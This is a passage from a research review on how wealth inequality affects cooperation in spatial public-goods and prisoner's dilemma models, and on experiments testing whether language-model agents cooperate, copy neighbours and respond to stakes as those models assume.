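As a result, the total share of cooperators was lower over part of the range than if everyone had contributed 0.5, but for r below 5 it was higher than if everyone had contributed 2. Whether inequality helps therefore depends on which equal population is used for comparison.

*Effects of inequality on a spatial evolutionary public goods game* (2021) reached a more favourable result by also varying productivity. In its model, players differ both in how much they invest and in the factor that multiplies their investment. Cooperation benefited from "aligned inequality", in which the players most able to invest also contribute the most. High contributors increased the collective benefit, and low contributors formed compact clusters that resisted defectors.

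The two results are compatible. In the model of Flores and colleagues, a unit from a large contributor produces no more than a unit from a small one, so large contributors bring higher risks without greater efficiency. If large contributors are also more productive, their groups gain a benefit that an equal population would lack. A wealth model therefore needs to specify whether rich players only stake more or also produce more per unit.

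### Does copying still make sense among unequal players?

All these lattice models assume that players copy neighbours who earn more. When players are unequal, a strategy that works well for a neighbour may work badly for the player who copies it. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) studies this problem in populations without a lattice, using a public-goods game with unequal contributions.

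They call a rule extrinsic if players look only at what others currently earn. Examples are the Fermi rule and the Moran process, in which successful players are more likely to pass on their strategy. Under an intrinsic rule, a player compares its payoff with what it could have earned by acting differently, or with a target of its own.

Foster and colleagues proved that the probability of cooperation has an upper bound under extrinsic rules and showed that it can exceed that bound under intrinsic rules. The proof covers games in which defectors earn more than cooperators in the same state of the population. On a lattice, cooperators inside a cluster can earn more than distant defectors, so the bound doesn't apply to the results of Lee and colleagues.

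Still, wealth helps cooperation on the ring largely because players copy others whose payoffs they couldn't obtain themselves. A defector worth 1 may copy a cooperator who earned 4 by playing with a partner worth 10 at c = 0.6. Under the poorer-party rule, the copier could earn only 0.4 by cooperating with that partner, but would earn 1 by defecting (own calculation, leaving out ε). A player who worked out its own prospects would have no reason to switch.

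### Unequal endowments in repeated games

Players who do consider their own prospects may instead cooperate because they would lose others' cooperation later if they defected now. In *Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks*, Li, Wu and Su (2025) calculated when full cooperation can last among such players. Their players receive a fixed endowment in every round and can belong to several groups. After each round, the game continues with probability δ. If anyone defects, the other members of the group stop contributing for good.

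For a single group of size G, a member with endowment e and productivity r has no reason to defect if

δ ≥ (G − r) × e / (sum of the other members' endowments, each multiplied by that member's productivity)

The numerator is proportional to what the member saves by keeping its endowment, and the denominator to what it loses when the others stop contributing. A richer member saves more and, if the total is fixed, loses less. The table applies the condition to a group of three in which everyone has a productivity of 2 (own calculation).

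| Share of the richest member | Share of each other member | Lowest δ for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | Impossible |

A member who holds more than two thirds of the endowment gains by defecting even if the game is certain to continue. This reverses the ring result, where the richest cooperators are the most secure. The results differ because the rich member of a mixed group depends on poor members' contributions, whereas a rich cooperator on the ring usually has rich partners.

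Equal endowments are best when all members are equally productive and every player belongs to the same number of groups. If productivity differs, an unequal distribution can support full cooperation at a lower δ. Rich, unproductive players who belong to few groups are the most likely to defect.

The researchers also examined 78,500 random networks of overlapping groups in which everyone had a productivity of 2. With equal endowments, full cooperation was possible in 96.29% of the networks. Giving the least connected quarter of the players 10% of the total endowment and the rest of the players 90% raised this to 99.79%. When players also shifted some of their contributions towards groups with less connected members, full cooperation became possible in every network.

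Inequality thus helped when it compensated for differences in position. But endowments in this model don't depend on past behaviour, so the model can't show whether accumulated wealth would go to the players who use it best.

*Inequality and cooperation in social networks* gives some support to the idea that inequality need not be harmful. In its experiment, human participants started with either equal or unequal endowments, and unequal endowments led to more cooperation in the last four rounds. Making wealth itself productive raised cooperation early in the experiment when endowments were unequal, and later when they were equal. Its effect on the last four rounds wasn't statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to cooperation already being close to its maximum. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about productive wealth.

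### Dividing the pool unequally

Wealth or success can also determine how much a player receives from the pool. In *Success-driven distribution of public goods promotes cooperation but preserves defection* (2011), more successful players received larger shares. This rule promoted cooperation but did not eliminate defectors. Defectors may have survived partly because those who did well by exploiting others also received larger shares.

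A rule that rewards cooperation directly can be much more effective. In *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) divided part of the pool equally and the rest according to scores members received from their neighbours. Each neighbour gave a cooperator a score equal to the share of cooperators in the group centred on that neighbour, and gave a defector the share of defectors with a minus sign. The lowest-scoring member of each group received nothing from the performance-based part unless all scores were equal.

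Consider a group of four cooperators with equal scores and one defector, with r = 3 (own calculation).

| Part of the pool divided equally | Each cooperator earns | The defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| 80% | 1.52 | 1.92 |
| 60% | 1.64 | 1.44 |

When 60% is divided equally, defecting is no longer more profitable than cooperating in this group. In simulations on a 50×50 lattice, reducing the equally divided part from 100% to 60% lowered the value of r at which cooperation appeared from about 3.4 to 2.0.

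The model gives cooperators a further advantage. Scores accumulate into a reputation, and players with an above-average reputation count as more successful when others decide whom to copy. This rule applied even when members divided the whole pool equally, so the threshold of 3.4 doesn't describe the ordinary public-goods game. Reputation works somewhat like wealth because it preserves the effects of past behaviour, but players can't increase it by exploiting others, as they can with wealth. The result therefore supports rewarding a record of cooperation but provides little evidence about rewarding wealth.

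### Wealth as force

In all the models so far, the worst a player can do to a cooperator is withhold its own contribution. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds fighters, who take resources by force. The players play pairwise games on a square lattice. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b against a cooperator, and all other payoffs between cooperators and defectors are zero. Any encounter that involves a fighter becomes a contest.

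Both players in a contest stake part of their accumulated resources, and the winner takes the loser's stake. A player who stakes x against an opponent who stakes y wins with probability

x^γ / (x^γ + y^γ)

The larger γ is, the more the contest favours the player with the larger stake. Fighters only redistribute what cooperators have created. All players lose 10% of their resources in each round, so a population without cooperators eventually has nothing left, a state the researchers call a dead economy.

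At γ = 0.45, fighters survived when players staked more than about 40% of their resources. They then coexisted with cooperators, while defectors disappeared. With 70% at stake, fighters and cooperators coexisted up to b of about 1.8, well beyond the point at which defectors would otherwise begin to spread. Fighters thus made cooperators more resistant to defectors, but they also took the place of some cooperators. At b = 1.1, where everyone would cooperate if stakes were small, fighters made up more than 40% of the population when players staked about 80% of their resources.

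Accumulated wealth attracts fighters because a poor fighter can win more than it risks. The table shows the average gain for a fighter that stakes 1 against a cooperator that stakes 4 (own calculation).

| γ | Fighter's chance of winning | Fighter's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 35% | +0.74 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 11% | −0.44 |

In the simulations, fighters died out when γ exceeded about 0.6. According to de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues, fighters lose more often as γ rises because cooperators are richer on average. Fighters probably disappear before γ reaches 1 because they also have to replace the 10% of their resources that they lose every round.

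The poorer-party rule would remove the fighters' advantage, which comes from risking a small stake to win a rich cooperator's larger one. If the cooperator in the example also had to stake only 1, each side would be equally likely to win or lose 1, and the fighter would gain nothing on average. The rule protects rich cooperators from both theft and defectors because nobody can take more from them than the poorer player has put at risk.

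## Do language-model agents play as the lattice models assume?

Accumulated wealth helps cooperators on a lattice only because players copy whoever earns more. A player keeps its strategy until it copies someone else. Neither assumption has to hold for a language-model agent, which reads a description of the game and of earlier rounds and chooses its move each time. It can ignore what its neighbours earn, and it can defect in the middle of a cluster of cooperators, where a lattice player would have no defector to copy. Several experiments show what language models do, and the most direct one repeats a lattice game that people had played earlier.

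### How people played on a lattice

The human experiment comes from Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoners Dilemma*. In it, 625 people played on a lattice with four neighbours each, and another 604 played on an irregular network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In each round, a player chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 against a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0.

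These payoffs follow those of an earlier lattice experiment, reported in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010). A player facing a defector earns nothing, whether it cooperates or defects. According to *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, experimenters chose this weak form of the prisoner's dilemma to make cooperation easier.

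If people copied the highest earner, cooperators should have done well. A cooperator on a straight boundary earns 21 from its three cooperating neighbours, while the defector opposite it earns 10. Even at the corner of a square cluster, the cooperator earns 14 and the defector beside it earns 10 (own calculation).

Theory also predicted that lattices and irregular networks would produce different levels of cooperation, though the direction depends on the model. In many models based on copying, irregular networks favour cooperation because a well-connected cooperator with cooperating neighbours earns a lot and has many potential imitators. Under death-birth updating with weak selection, irregular networks usually make cooperation harder.

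In the experiment, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then settled at about the same level on both networks. Averaged over all rounds, people cooperated 36.8% of the time on the lattice and 40.5% on the irregular network.

The explanation seems to be that people did not copy high earners. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that participants were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round. They concluded that people considered their neighbours' actions but not their payoffs. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) models this behaviour with three types of player: cooperators, defectors and "moody conditional cooperators", who respond to their neighbours' last moves and their own. In this model, the level of cooperation was the same on very different networks and without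 any network.

This problem is more serious for wealth weighting than for lattice models in general. If a player's next move depends only on past moves, multiplying payoffs by wealth changes who gets rich, but players cooperate just as often as they would with fixed stakes.

*Do people imitate when making decisions?* did find some copying. Groups of 16 people played 50 rounds on a 4×4 lattice, where some saw only their neighbours' actions and others also saw their neighbours' earnings. Those who saw earnings imitated neighbours who had earned more, especially when the difference was large, which is roughly what the Fermi rule assumes. But this doesn't necessarily make cooperation common. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed the decisions of 400 people on fixed or constantly changing lattices and noted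 that people cooperate much less than theoretical models predict.

Fixed neighbours may help people cooperate only when the benefit is large relative to the cost. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* describes a model in which players learn from their own payoffs instead of copying others. With two neighbours each, fixed links raised cooperation when the benefit was six times the cost but not when it was twice the cost, and both results match human experiments. In the donation game, these ratios correspond to c = 1/6 and c = 1/2. On the wealth-weighted ring, wealth makes the difference only when c is above 1/2, but fixed links had already stopped raising cooperation at c = 1/2.

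### Language models in the same experiment

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated the human experiment with a language-model agent at each site, using the original networks and payoffs. In each round, an agent read its own and its neighbours' last choices and earnings, and its goal was to maximise its own earnings. In the prompt, the researchers called the two actions green and brown so that the agents would be less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. They also told the agents that their neighbours were human, which substantially affected the agents' behaviour.

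The researchers first compared nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the lattice. Cooperation differed widely between them and was highest for Qwen3 32B. Versions with modified alignment training also behaved differently from the originals. The researchers used a version of Meta's Llama 4 in the remaining experiments because it came closest to the human average, so its similarity to people on this measure is partly a result of that selection.

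The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed links | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Irregular network, fixed links | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, links rewired every round | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Irregular network, links rewired every round | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

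Like people, the agents cooperated at similar rates on the two fixed networks. In the control condition, every player kept the same number of neighbours but got new ones each round, so no lasting clusters could form. People cooperated about 8 percentage points more with fixed links than with rewired ones on both networks. For the Llama 4 agents, fixed links raised cooperation by 5 points on the lattice but lowered it by 5 points on the irregular network. The lattice argument depends on lasting neighbours increasing cooperation, which did not happen consistently with these agents. However, most conditions were simulated only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

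People also differed from one another more than the agents did. On the fixed irregular network, a simple model in which everyone cooperates at random with the same probability matched the variation among people better than the Llama 4 agents did. The model had the advantage of using the human average as that probability, but it also assumes that all players are alike.

In the lattice models, a player keeps its strategy from round to round. Llama 4 agents on the fixed lattice repeated their previous move 57.9% of the time. Agents that ignored the past and cooperated with probability 0.291 in every round would do so 58.7% of the time. People repeated their move 64.0% of the time, compared with an expected 53.5% if they had also chosen without regard to the past (own calculation). The Llama 4 agents thus showed little sign of a lasting strategy.

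This would make it hard for cooperators to accumulate wealth. In Chadefaux and Helbing's simulations, cooperators became rich because they had four cooperating neighbours in many consecutive rounds. If neighbours' moves were independent, an agent would have four cooperating neighbours in only about 0.7% of rounds (own calculation).

The agents reacted to their neighbours differently from people. In the human experiment, the probability of cooperating changed roughly in a straight line with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, and the line depended on the player's own last move. The agents' responses were often steeper and did not consistently follow a straight line. After an agent on the lattice defected, the relationship ran in the opposite direction from the human one. After an agent cooperated, its probability of cooperating again typically differed from the human value by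 about 40 percentage points. Replacing 20% of the agents with players who chose at random reduced this difference to about 26 points.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues relate each choice to the neighbours' actions, not their earnings. Their results therefore don't show whether agents tended to copy neighbours who earned more, the behaviour that matters most for wealth weighting.

They also varied the agents' sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Drawing it at random between 0 and 2 hardly changed how cooperation varied between agents. In the lattice models, "temperature" instead measures noise in copying.

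Network structure can matter more for other agents. In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) placed 50 agents on several networks. Each agent ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, and was given a Myers-Briggs personality description. Cooperation stayed highest on a regular network with four neighbours per agent. It fell as Qiu replaced more local links with random long-distance ones, which may have exposed clusters of cooperators to exploitation.

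This resembles the lattice result, but copying probably didn't cause it. Each agent chose a separate action for each neighbour, so it could punish a defector without harming anyone else. Its choices depended on its personality, its history with that neighbour and the neighbourhood's recent moves. In two-player games, agents with "thinking" personalities cooperated 22% of the time and those with "feeling" personalities 76%. The personality descriptions thus gave agents a lasting tendency to cooperate or defect, but the agents had no rule for copying a more successful neighbour's tendency.

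### When payoffs grow

Under the poorer-party rule, two players' wealth multiplies every payoff in their game by the same number. Standard game theory predicts that this scaling has no effect on how they play. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to this kind of scaling in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*.

Each of five commercial models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the cooperator received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and ran 10,000 games in five languages.

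| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Range | Change as payoffs grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.371 | 0.452 | 0.081 | Dipped, then recovered |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 | 0.680 | 0.243 | Rose, then levelled off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.682 | 0.872 | 0.190 | Stayed high throughout |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.399 | 0.494 | 0.095 | Fell slightly |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 | 0.910 | 0.636 | Rose steeply |

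The average over all five models varied by only 0.154, because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Most of the change occurred at factors of 1 or below. Between 1 and 1,000, the models showed no common pattern.

The researchers can't explain why the size of the numbers matters. Language models may handle small decimals differently from whole numbers, or the prompt's wording may influence them more when the penalties look tiny. The models also may not always have understood the game. Each agent's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when described as selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at larger scales too. Han and colleagues checked that they had scored the moves correctly, but this doesn't show that the models understood the dilemma.

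They compared the results with an evolutionary model in which 100 players copy one another under the Fermi rule. The players use four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, repeat the partner's last move, or keep a move that worked and change one that didn't. Larger payoffs make copying less random. With the comparison's β of 0.1, a strategy that earns 4 more at the original payoff scale has a 60% chance of being copied. The chance is 50.1% when payoffs are multiplied by 0.01 and 98% when they are multiplied by 10 (own calculation).

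In this evolutionary model, defection takes over almost completely as payoffs grow. In the pooled language models, it became less common, mainly because of GPT and Grok. At factors of 0.25 and above, the language-model agents most resembled "always defect" in 26% to 31% of cases, compared with 45% to 100% in the evolutionary model. Defection also rose with payoffs in all 80 variants of the evolutionary model that the researchers tried, so the contrast doesn't depend on one choice of parameters.

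The contrast does not contradict the wealth-weighted ring. The evolutionary model has no lattice to protect cooperators, so less random copying helps defectors. On the ring, Lee and colleagues divide payoffs by the copier's wealth, so equal growth for everyone has no effect. But that division assumes agents treat a game with larger numbers as the same game, and the experiment contradicts this assumption.

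The largest of the ten factors is 100,000 times the smallest. Wealth-weighted stakes can change by much more than that in one simulation. On the ring with c = 0.6 and ε = 0.01, a player surrounded by equally rich cooperators multiplies its wealth, and thus its stakes, by 100,000 in about 366 steps (own calculation). An agent's tendency to cooperate could therefore change during the run only because the numbers in its prompt had grown.

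With agents like Grok 4.20, the size of payoffs alone could produce what looks like evidence for the wealth mechanism. Rich clusters would cooperate because their payoffs were large, and poor areas would defect because theirs were small, even if no agent copied another. With agents like Qwen3, growing payoffs would slightly weaken cooperation. An experimenter could separate the effect of payoff size from the wealth mechanism by raising everyone's stakes equally in a control group, or by stating payoffs as a share of wealth.

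Each game in the experiment kept the same factor for all ten rounds, so stakes never depended on past earnings. The experiment had no lattice, and different language models never played each other. The results show that raising the stakes can change cooperation directly, but they don't show how a mixed population with unequal wealth would develop.

At factors of 0.25 and above, 54% of Qwen3's ten-round records fitted exactly one of the four simple strategies, compared with 3.5% of Claude's. In all five models, an agent's own last move affected its next choice more than its partner's last move did. Some language models therefore come closer than others to keeping a strategy as lattice players do, though this persistence is only a tendency.

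### Training and memory

In Brede's lattice model, cooperators did better when players took past payoffs into account. But among language-model agents, a longer record of past rounds often reduces cooperation.

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three training stages in each of seven families of open-weight models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A base model has only learned to predict text. A fine-tuned model has also learned from example answers, and an aligned model has had further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last 2 or the last 40 rounds.

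The table shows how cooperation changed with the longer record, averaged over six games. The other two columns give cooperation rates with 40 visible rounds, as cooperating became less attractive.

| Training stage | Change from 2 to 40 visible rounds | Public-goods game | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 points | 60% to 57% | 54% to 54% |
| Fine-tuned | −8.1 points | 43% to 34% | 16% to 13% |
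| Aligned | −10.9 points | 42% to 31% | 12% to 9% |

In the public-goods game, each member's return per unit contributed fell from 0.8 to 0.4. The donation game had three players, and each cooperator paid once to help both of the others. The cost-benefit ratio per recipient rose from about 0.42 to 0.91 (own calculation). These ratios cover most of the range in which wealth helped cooperators on the ring, but trained models rarely cooperated at any of them.

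Training may not simply have made the models less cooperative. Base models cooperated a little over half the time in both of these games, almost regardless of the payoffs, so some of their cooperation may have been close to guessing. Trained models responded more to the costs. In single public-goods decisions with no history, aligned models contributed 9 points more than fine-tuned ones, but this advantage disappeared in repeated play.

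Liu and colleagues suggest that withdrawal can reinforce itself. When one agent defects, the others see this in their records and contribute less, and agents don't readily resume contributing. To separate the effect of the record from that of the play that produced it, they gave models the same public-goods decision with and without a record of past rounds. When the instructions said that the game would probably continue, aligned models contributed 22 points less with the record than without it, and fine-tuned models contributed 16 points less.

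In the ring model, defectors can enter a block of cooperators only at its ends, so the block can't collapse from within. A language-model agent anywhere in the block can defect and lead its neighbours to defect in turn. Wealth would offer little protection if agents stopped cooperating because of what their neighbours did rather than what they earned.

Commercial models also changed their behaviour during public-goods games. In Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues' *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three agents played ten rounds with r set to 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. Withholding a contribution of 10 gained an agent 6.33 at the lowest r and 0.33 at the highest (own calculation). The agents' cooperation depended on these incentives, and they shifted towards defection near the end of the game, whose length they knew in advance. A lattice player who copies past success has no such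 reason to treat the last round differently.

### Contributions that ignore the stakes

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial language models in another group game and found that most contributed almost the same amount whatever was at stake. The agents played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each had 40 units to begin with, and in every round it chose whether to pay nothing, 2 units or 4 units towards a common target of 120. If the group missed the target, there was a probability p that every agent would lose whatever it had left.

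If each agent contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, the group reaches it and each agent keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each agent keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, which is 36 at p = 0.1 and 4 at p = 0.9. If agents care only about average payoffs, the group therefore does best by contributing nothing when p is below 1/2 and by contributing just enough to reach the target when p is above 1/2.

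Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive risk. In the original experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, but no group did when it was 10%. A strong dislike of risk might account for the models' contributions at low risk, but it can't explain why most of them contributed when there was no risk. The table gives average contributions with the original prompt and then with a neutral one that told each agent to care only about its own final payoff.

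| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, own payoff | p = 0.1, own payoff | p = 0.9, own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the stated goal, Claude and Gemini stopped contributing when there was no risk, but a 10% risk was enough to restore the full equal share. Only GPT-5.6 Luna changed from low contributions at low risk to the equal share at high risk. When asked in separate calls which choice paid more on average at different risks, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, yet they contributed almost the same amount in each case.

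The models responded more to other players than to the risk. Huynh and colleagues placed single agents with five scripted partners that always contributed the same amount. For four of the models, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. This resembles the human lattice experiment, where people responded to their neighbours' actions but not to their neighbours' payoffs. But the agents didn't always respond sensibly. When their partners never contributed, Qwen3 agents still contributed an average of 12 units after the target had become impossible to reach.

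Gemini contributed exactly the same amount in every round in 99.7% of cases, which is closer to a lattice player's fixed strategy than Llama 4's changing moves are. A population of such agents could sustain cooperation without accumulated wealth, at least until someone replaced the agents according to their earnings. But larger stakes wouldn't make them cooperate more, since their contributions barely changed with the stakes.

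Groups that mixed models were less reliable. Qwen3 agents usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen3 agent did so in only 11 of 30 games. This problem would not appear in experiments where every agent runs on the same model.

### Putting wealth on the lattice

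None of these language-model experiments used accumulated earnings to set the stakes of later games between neighbours on a lattice. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' agents played on a lattice, but their payoffs were fixed. In the collective-risk game, all agents began with 40 units, and what they had left did not change the contributions available to them. Zhang and Shang's agents accumulated wealth, but it did not affect their stakes, and they did not play on a lattice.

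Wealth could still affect agents that don't copy anyone if they plan ahead. Suppose two equally rich agents play one donation game per round under the poorer-party rule. The game continues with probability δ after each round, and an agent whose partner defects never cooperates again. If both keep cooperating, their wealth grows by a factor of 1 + ε(1 − c) per round, so the stakes grow too. Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting if

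δ × [1 + ε(1 − c)] ≥ c

With fixed stakes, cooperation requires δ ≥ c. At c = 0.6, growing stakes lower the required δ from 0.60 to about 0.598 when ε is 0.01, and to about 0.43 when ε is 1 (own calculation). Wealth weighting gives planners another reason to cooperate, but the effect is tiny unless they risk a large part of their wealth.

Current evidence suggests that language models respond only weakly to the prospect of another round. Liu and colleagues gave models identical past records and told them either that the current round was the last or that another would follow with 99% probability. Averaged over all training stages, the 99% chance of another round raised cooperation in the donation game from 61% to 64% and made almost no difference in the public-goods game. But in a game about restraint in using a common resource, it raised cooperation from 44% to 59%, so the models don't ignore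 the future altogether. The experiment used small models, and stronger ones may plan further ahead.

To show how wealth affects cooperation, an experiment could compare agents playing on the same lattice with fixed stakes, with stakes that grow equally for everyone, and with stakes that depend on the poorer neighbour's wealth. Showing neighbours' earnings to only half of the groups would reveal whether agents copy success, as it did for people on the 4×4 lattice. If cooperation increased only when stakes depended on wealth and agents could see their neighbours' earnings, copying would be the likely cause. If it increased just as much when earnings were hidden, the agents would have to be responding to their own stakes or to their neighbours' moves.

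## Can selection among AI agents work like copying on a lattice?

Language-model agents may not copy their more successful neighbours, but users and developers can spread profitable behaviour by keeping the agents that earn most and reusing their prompts. This works even when no agent looks at another's earnings. Experiments since 2024 show that such selection can change how a population of agents behaves, but where cooperation survived, it depended on reputation, retaliation or small groups. None of the experiments tested whether clusters of rich neighbours protect cooperators, as they do on the ring.

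### What selection needs

Selection requires that agents differ from one another, that new agents resemble existing ones, and that some agents are more likely than others to last or be copied. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, argue that deployed agents meet all three conditions because they run on different models and prompts, later agents learn from earlier ones, and users favour those that do their tasks well.

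Lattice models meet the same conditions, but their players copy a strategy exactly. Inheritance is less exact among AI agents, because a person or a model often rewrites a prompt before reusing it. The rewriting can push behaviour in one direction even if nobody selects for that change.

Agents can also copy one another directly, but this doesn't guarantee that successful behaviour spreads. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), language-model agents copied their neighbours' guesses more often than people did, but their copying was only weakly related to payoffs.

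The outcome also depends on who selects the agents. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* regards selecting prompts and models by human benchmarks as domestication. A breeder can keep cooperative agents that earn little, so the lattice results are most relevant where people select agents by their earnings.

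### The donor game of 2024

Vallinder and Hughes published the first closely analogous experiment in December 2024. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. In each round, the researchers paired them at random, and one agent in each pair could give away any part of its resources, with the other receiving twice that amount. Agents alternated between giving and receiving, and never met the same partner twice.

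The richer half of the agents then survived, and six new agents replaced the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own modified versions. Every agent started each generation with 10 units, and each run lasted 10 generations. All agents in a run used the same language model.

Giving up 1 unit to provide 2 corresponds to a cost-benefit ratio of c = 1/2 in the donation game. Agents give from what they have accumulated, so the amounts at stake can grow with past success. If nobody gives, everyone ends a generation with 10 units. The average is about 394 units (own calculation) if every donor gives half of its resources, and 30,720 if every donor gives everything.

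Unlike the poorer-party rule, this game limits a gift only by the donor's wealth. A donor with 100 units can give 50 to a recipient with 10, who receives double the gift and then has 110. Being rich therefore doesn't protect a generous agent from a poor one that gives nothing back.

In a second version, donors could also spend units to punish a recipient, who lost two units for each one spent. The table summarises five runs per model in each version. Newer models have since replaced all three.

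| Model | Average resources over the generations | Effect of allowing punishment | Encounters with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose | Higher resources | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable rise | Much lower resources | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly | Little change | 1.65% |

Gemini agents punished so often that they destroyed much of their wealth. Claude agents did better when they could punish, although they did so only a handful of times across all five runs (own calculation). The threat alone may have encouraged generosity, but chance may also explain part of the difference, because runs with the same model varied widely.

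Without punishment, Claude agents failed to build cooperation in two of five runs. Average first-generation donations were 44% and 47% in those runs, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum level of generosity at the start. The evidence is thin, however, because even if initial generosity had no effect, the two failed runs would be the two least generous by chance in 1 of 10 cases (own calculation). In several Gemini runs, cooperation also rose for a while before it crashed.

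### Reputation instead of clusters

Random pairing kept generous agents from forming lasting clusters. Donors could instead judge a recipient by its reputation, because they saw what share of its resources it had given away when it was last a donor, and to whom. They also saw what that earlier partner had given before, and so on for up to three rounds.

In theory, helping only those who have helped others can keep free riders out if q > c, where q is the probability of knowing a recipient's record and c is the amount the donor gives divided by the amount the recipient gets. After the first round, donors in this experiment always had some record of the recipient, so q was close to 1, well above c, which was 1/2. All three models showed the same overall pattern when gifts were multiplied by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2, which changes c to about 0.67 or 0.33.

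The length of the record mattered more. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation rose less among Claude agents and did not rise among Gemini agents. Donors can't tell from a single donation whether a stingy agent was exploiting a generous partner or refusing to help a free rider. A longer record lets them tell, but it may also have helped by showing them how generous the rest of the population was.

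Reputation can also support cooperation without selection. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), an agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 reasoned that defecting would gain it 1 unit now but lose it other agents' help later.

### Newer models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested selection among newer models, using an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment instead of the donor game. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, then turned them into code. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds. In a population of 12 agents, higher earners were more likely to pass on their attitude, and each run ended when all 12 had the same attitude.

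The table shows how often an attitude took over in 500 runs with the standard prompt. The last row gives the shares expected if payoffs had no influence.

| Model | Cooperative wins, equal start | Aggressive wins, equal start | Aggressive wins, 8 of 12 aggressive at start | Same start, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 2% | 24% | 61% |
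| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 14% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53% | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Across three prompt styles, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 cases with an equal start. Several of these were near-ties with the neutral attitude, whose strategies almost always cooperated with cooperative ones. The more reliable result is that the aggressive attitude won less often than chance in all 12.

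Cooperative strategies did well because they could retaliate, so exploiting them brought little profit over a match of 1,000 rounds. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned only about 1.08 per round against its cooperative ones, while two cooperative strategies playing each other earned 3 each. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggressive strategies won more often in every case, probably because accidental defections also triggered retaliation.

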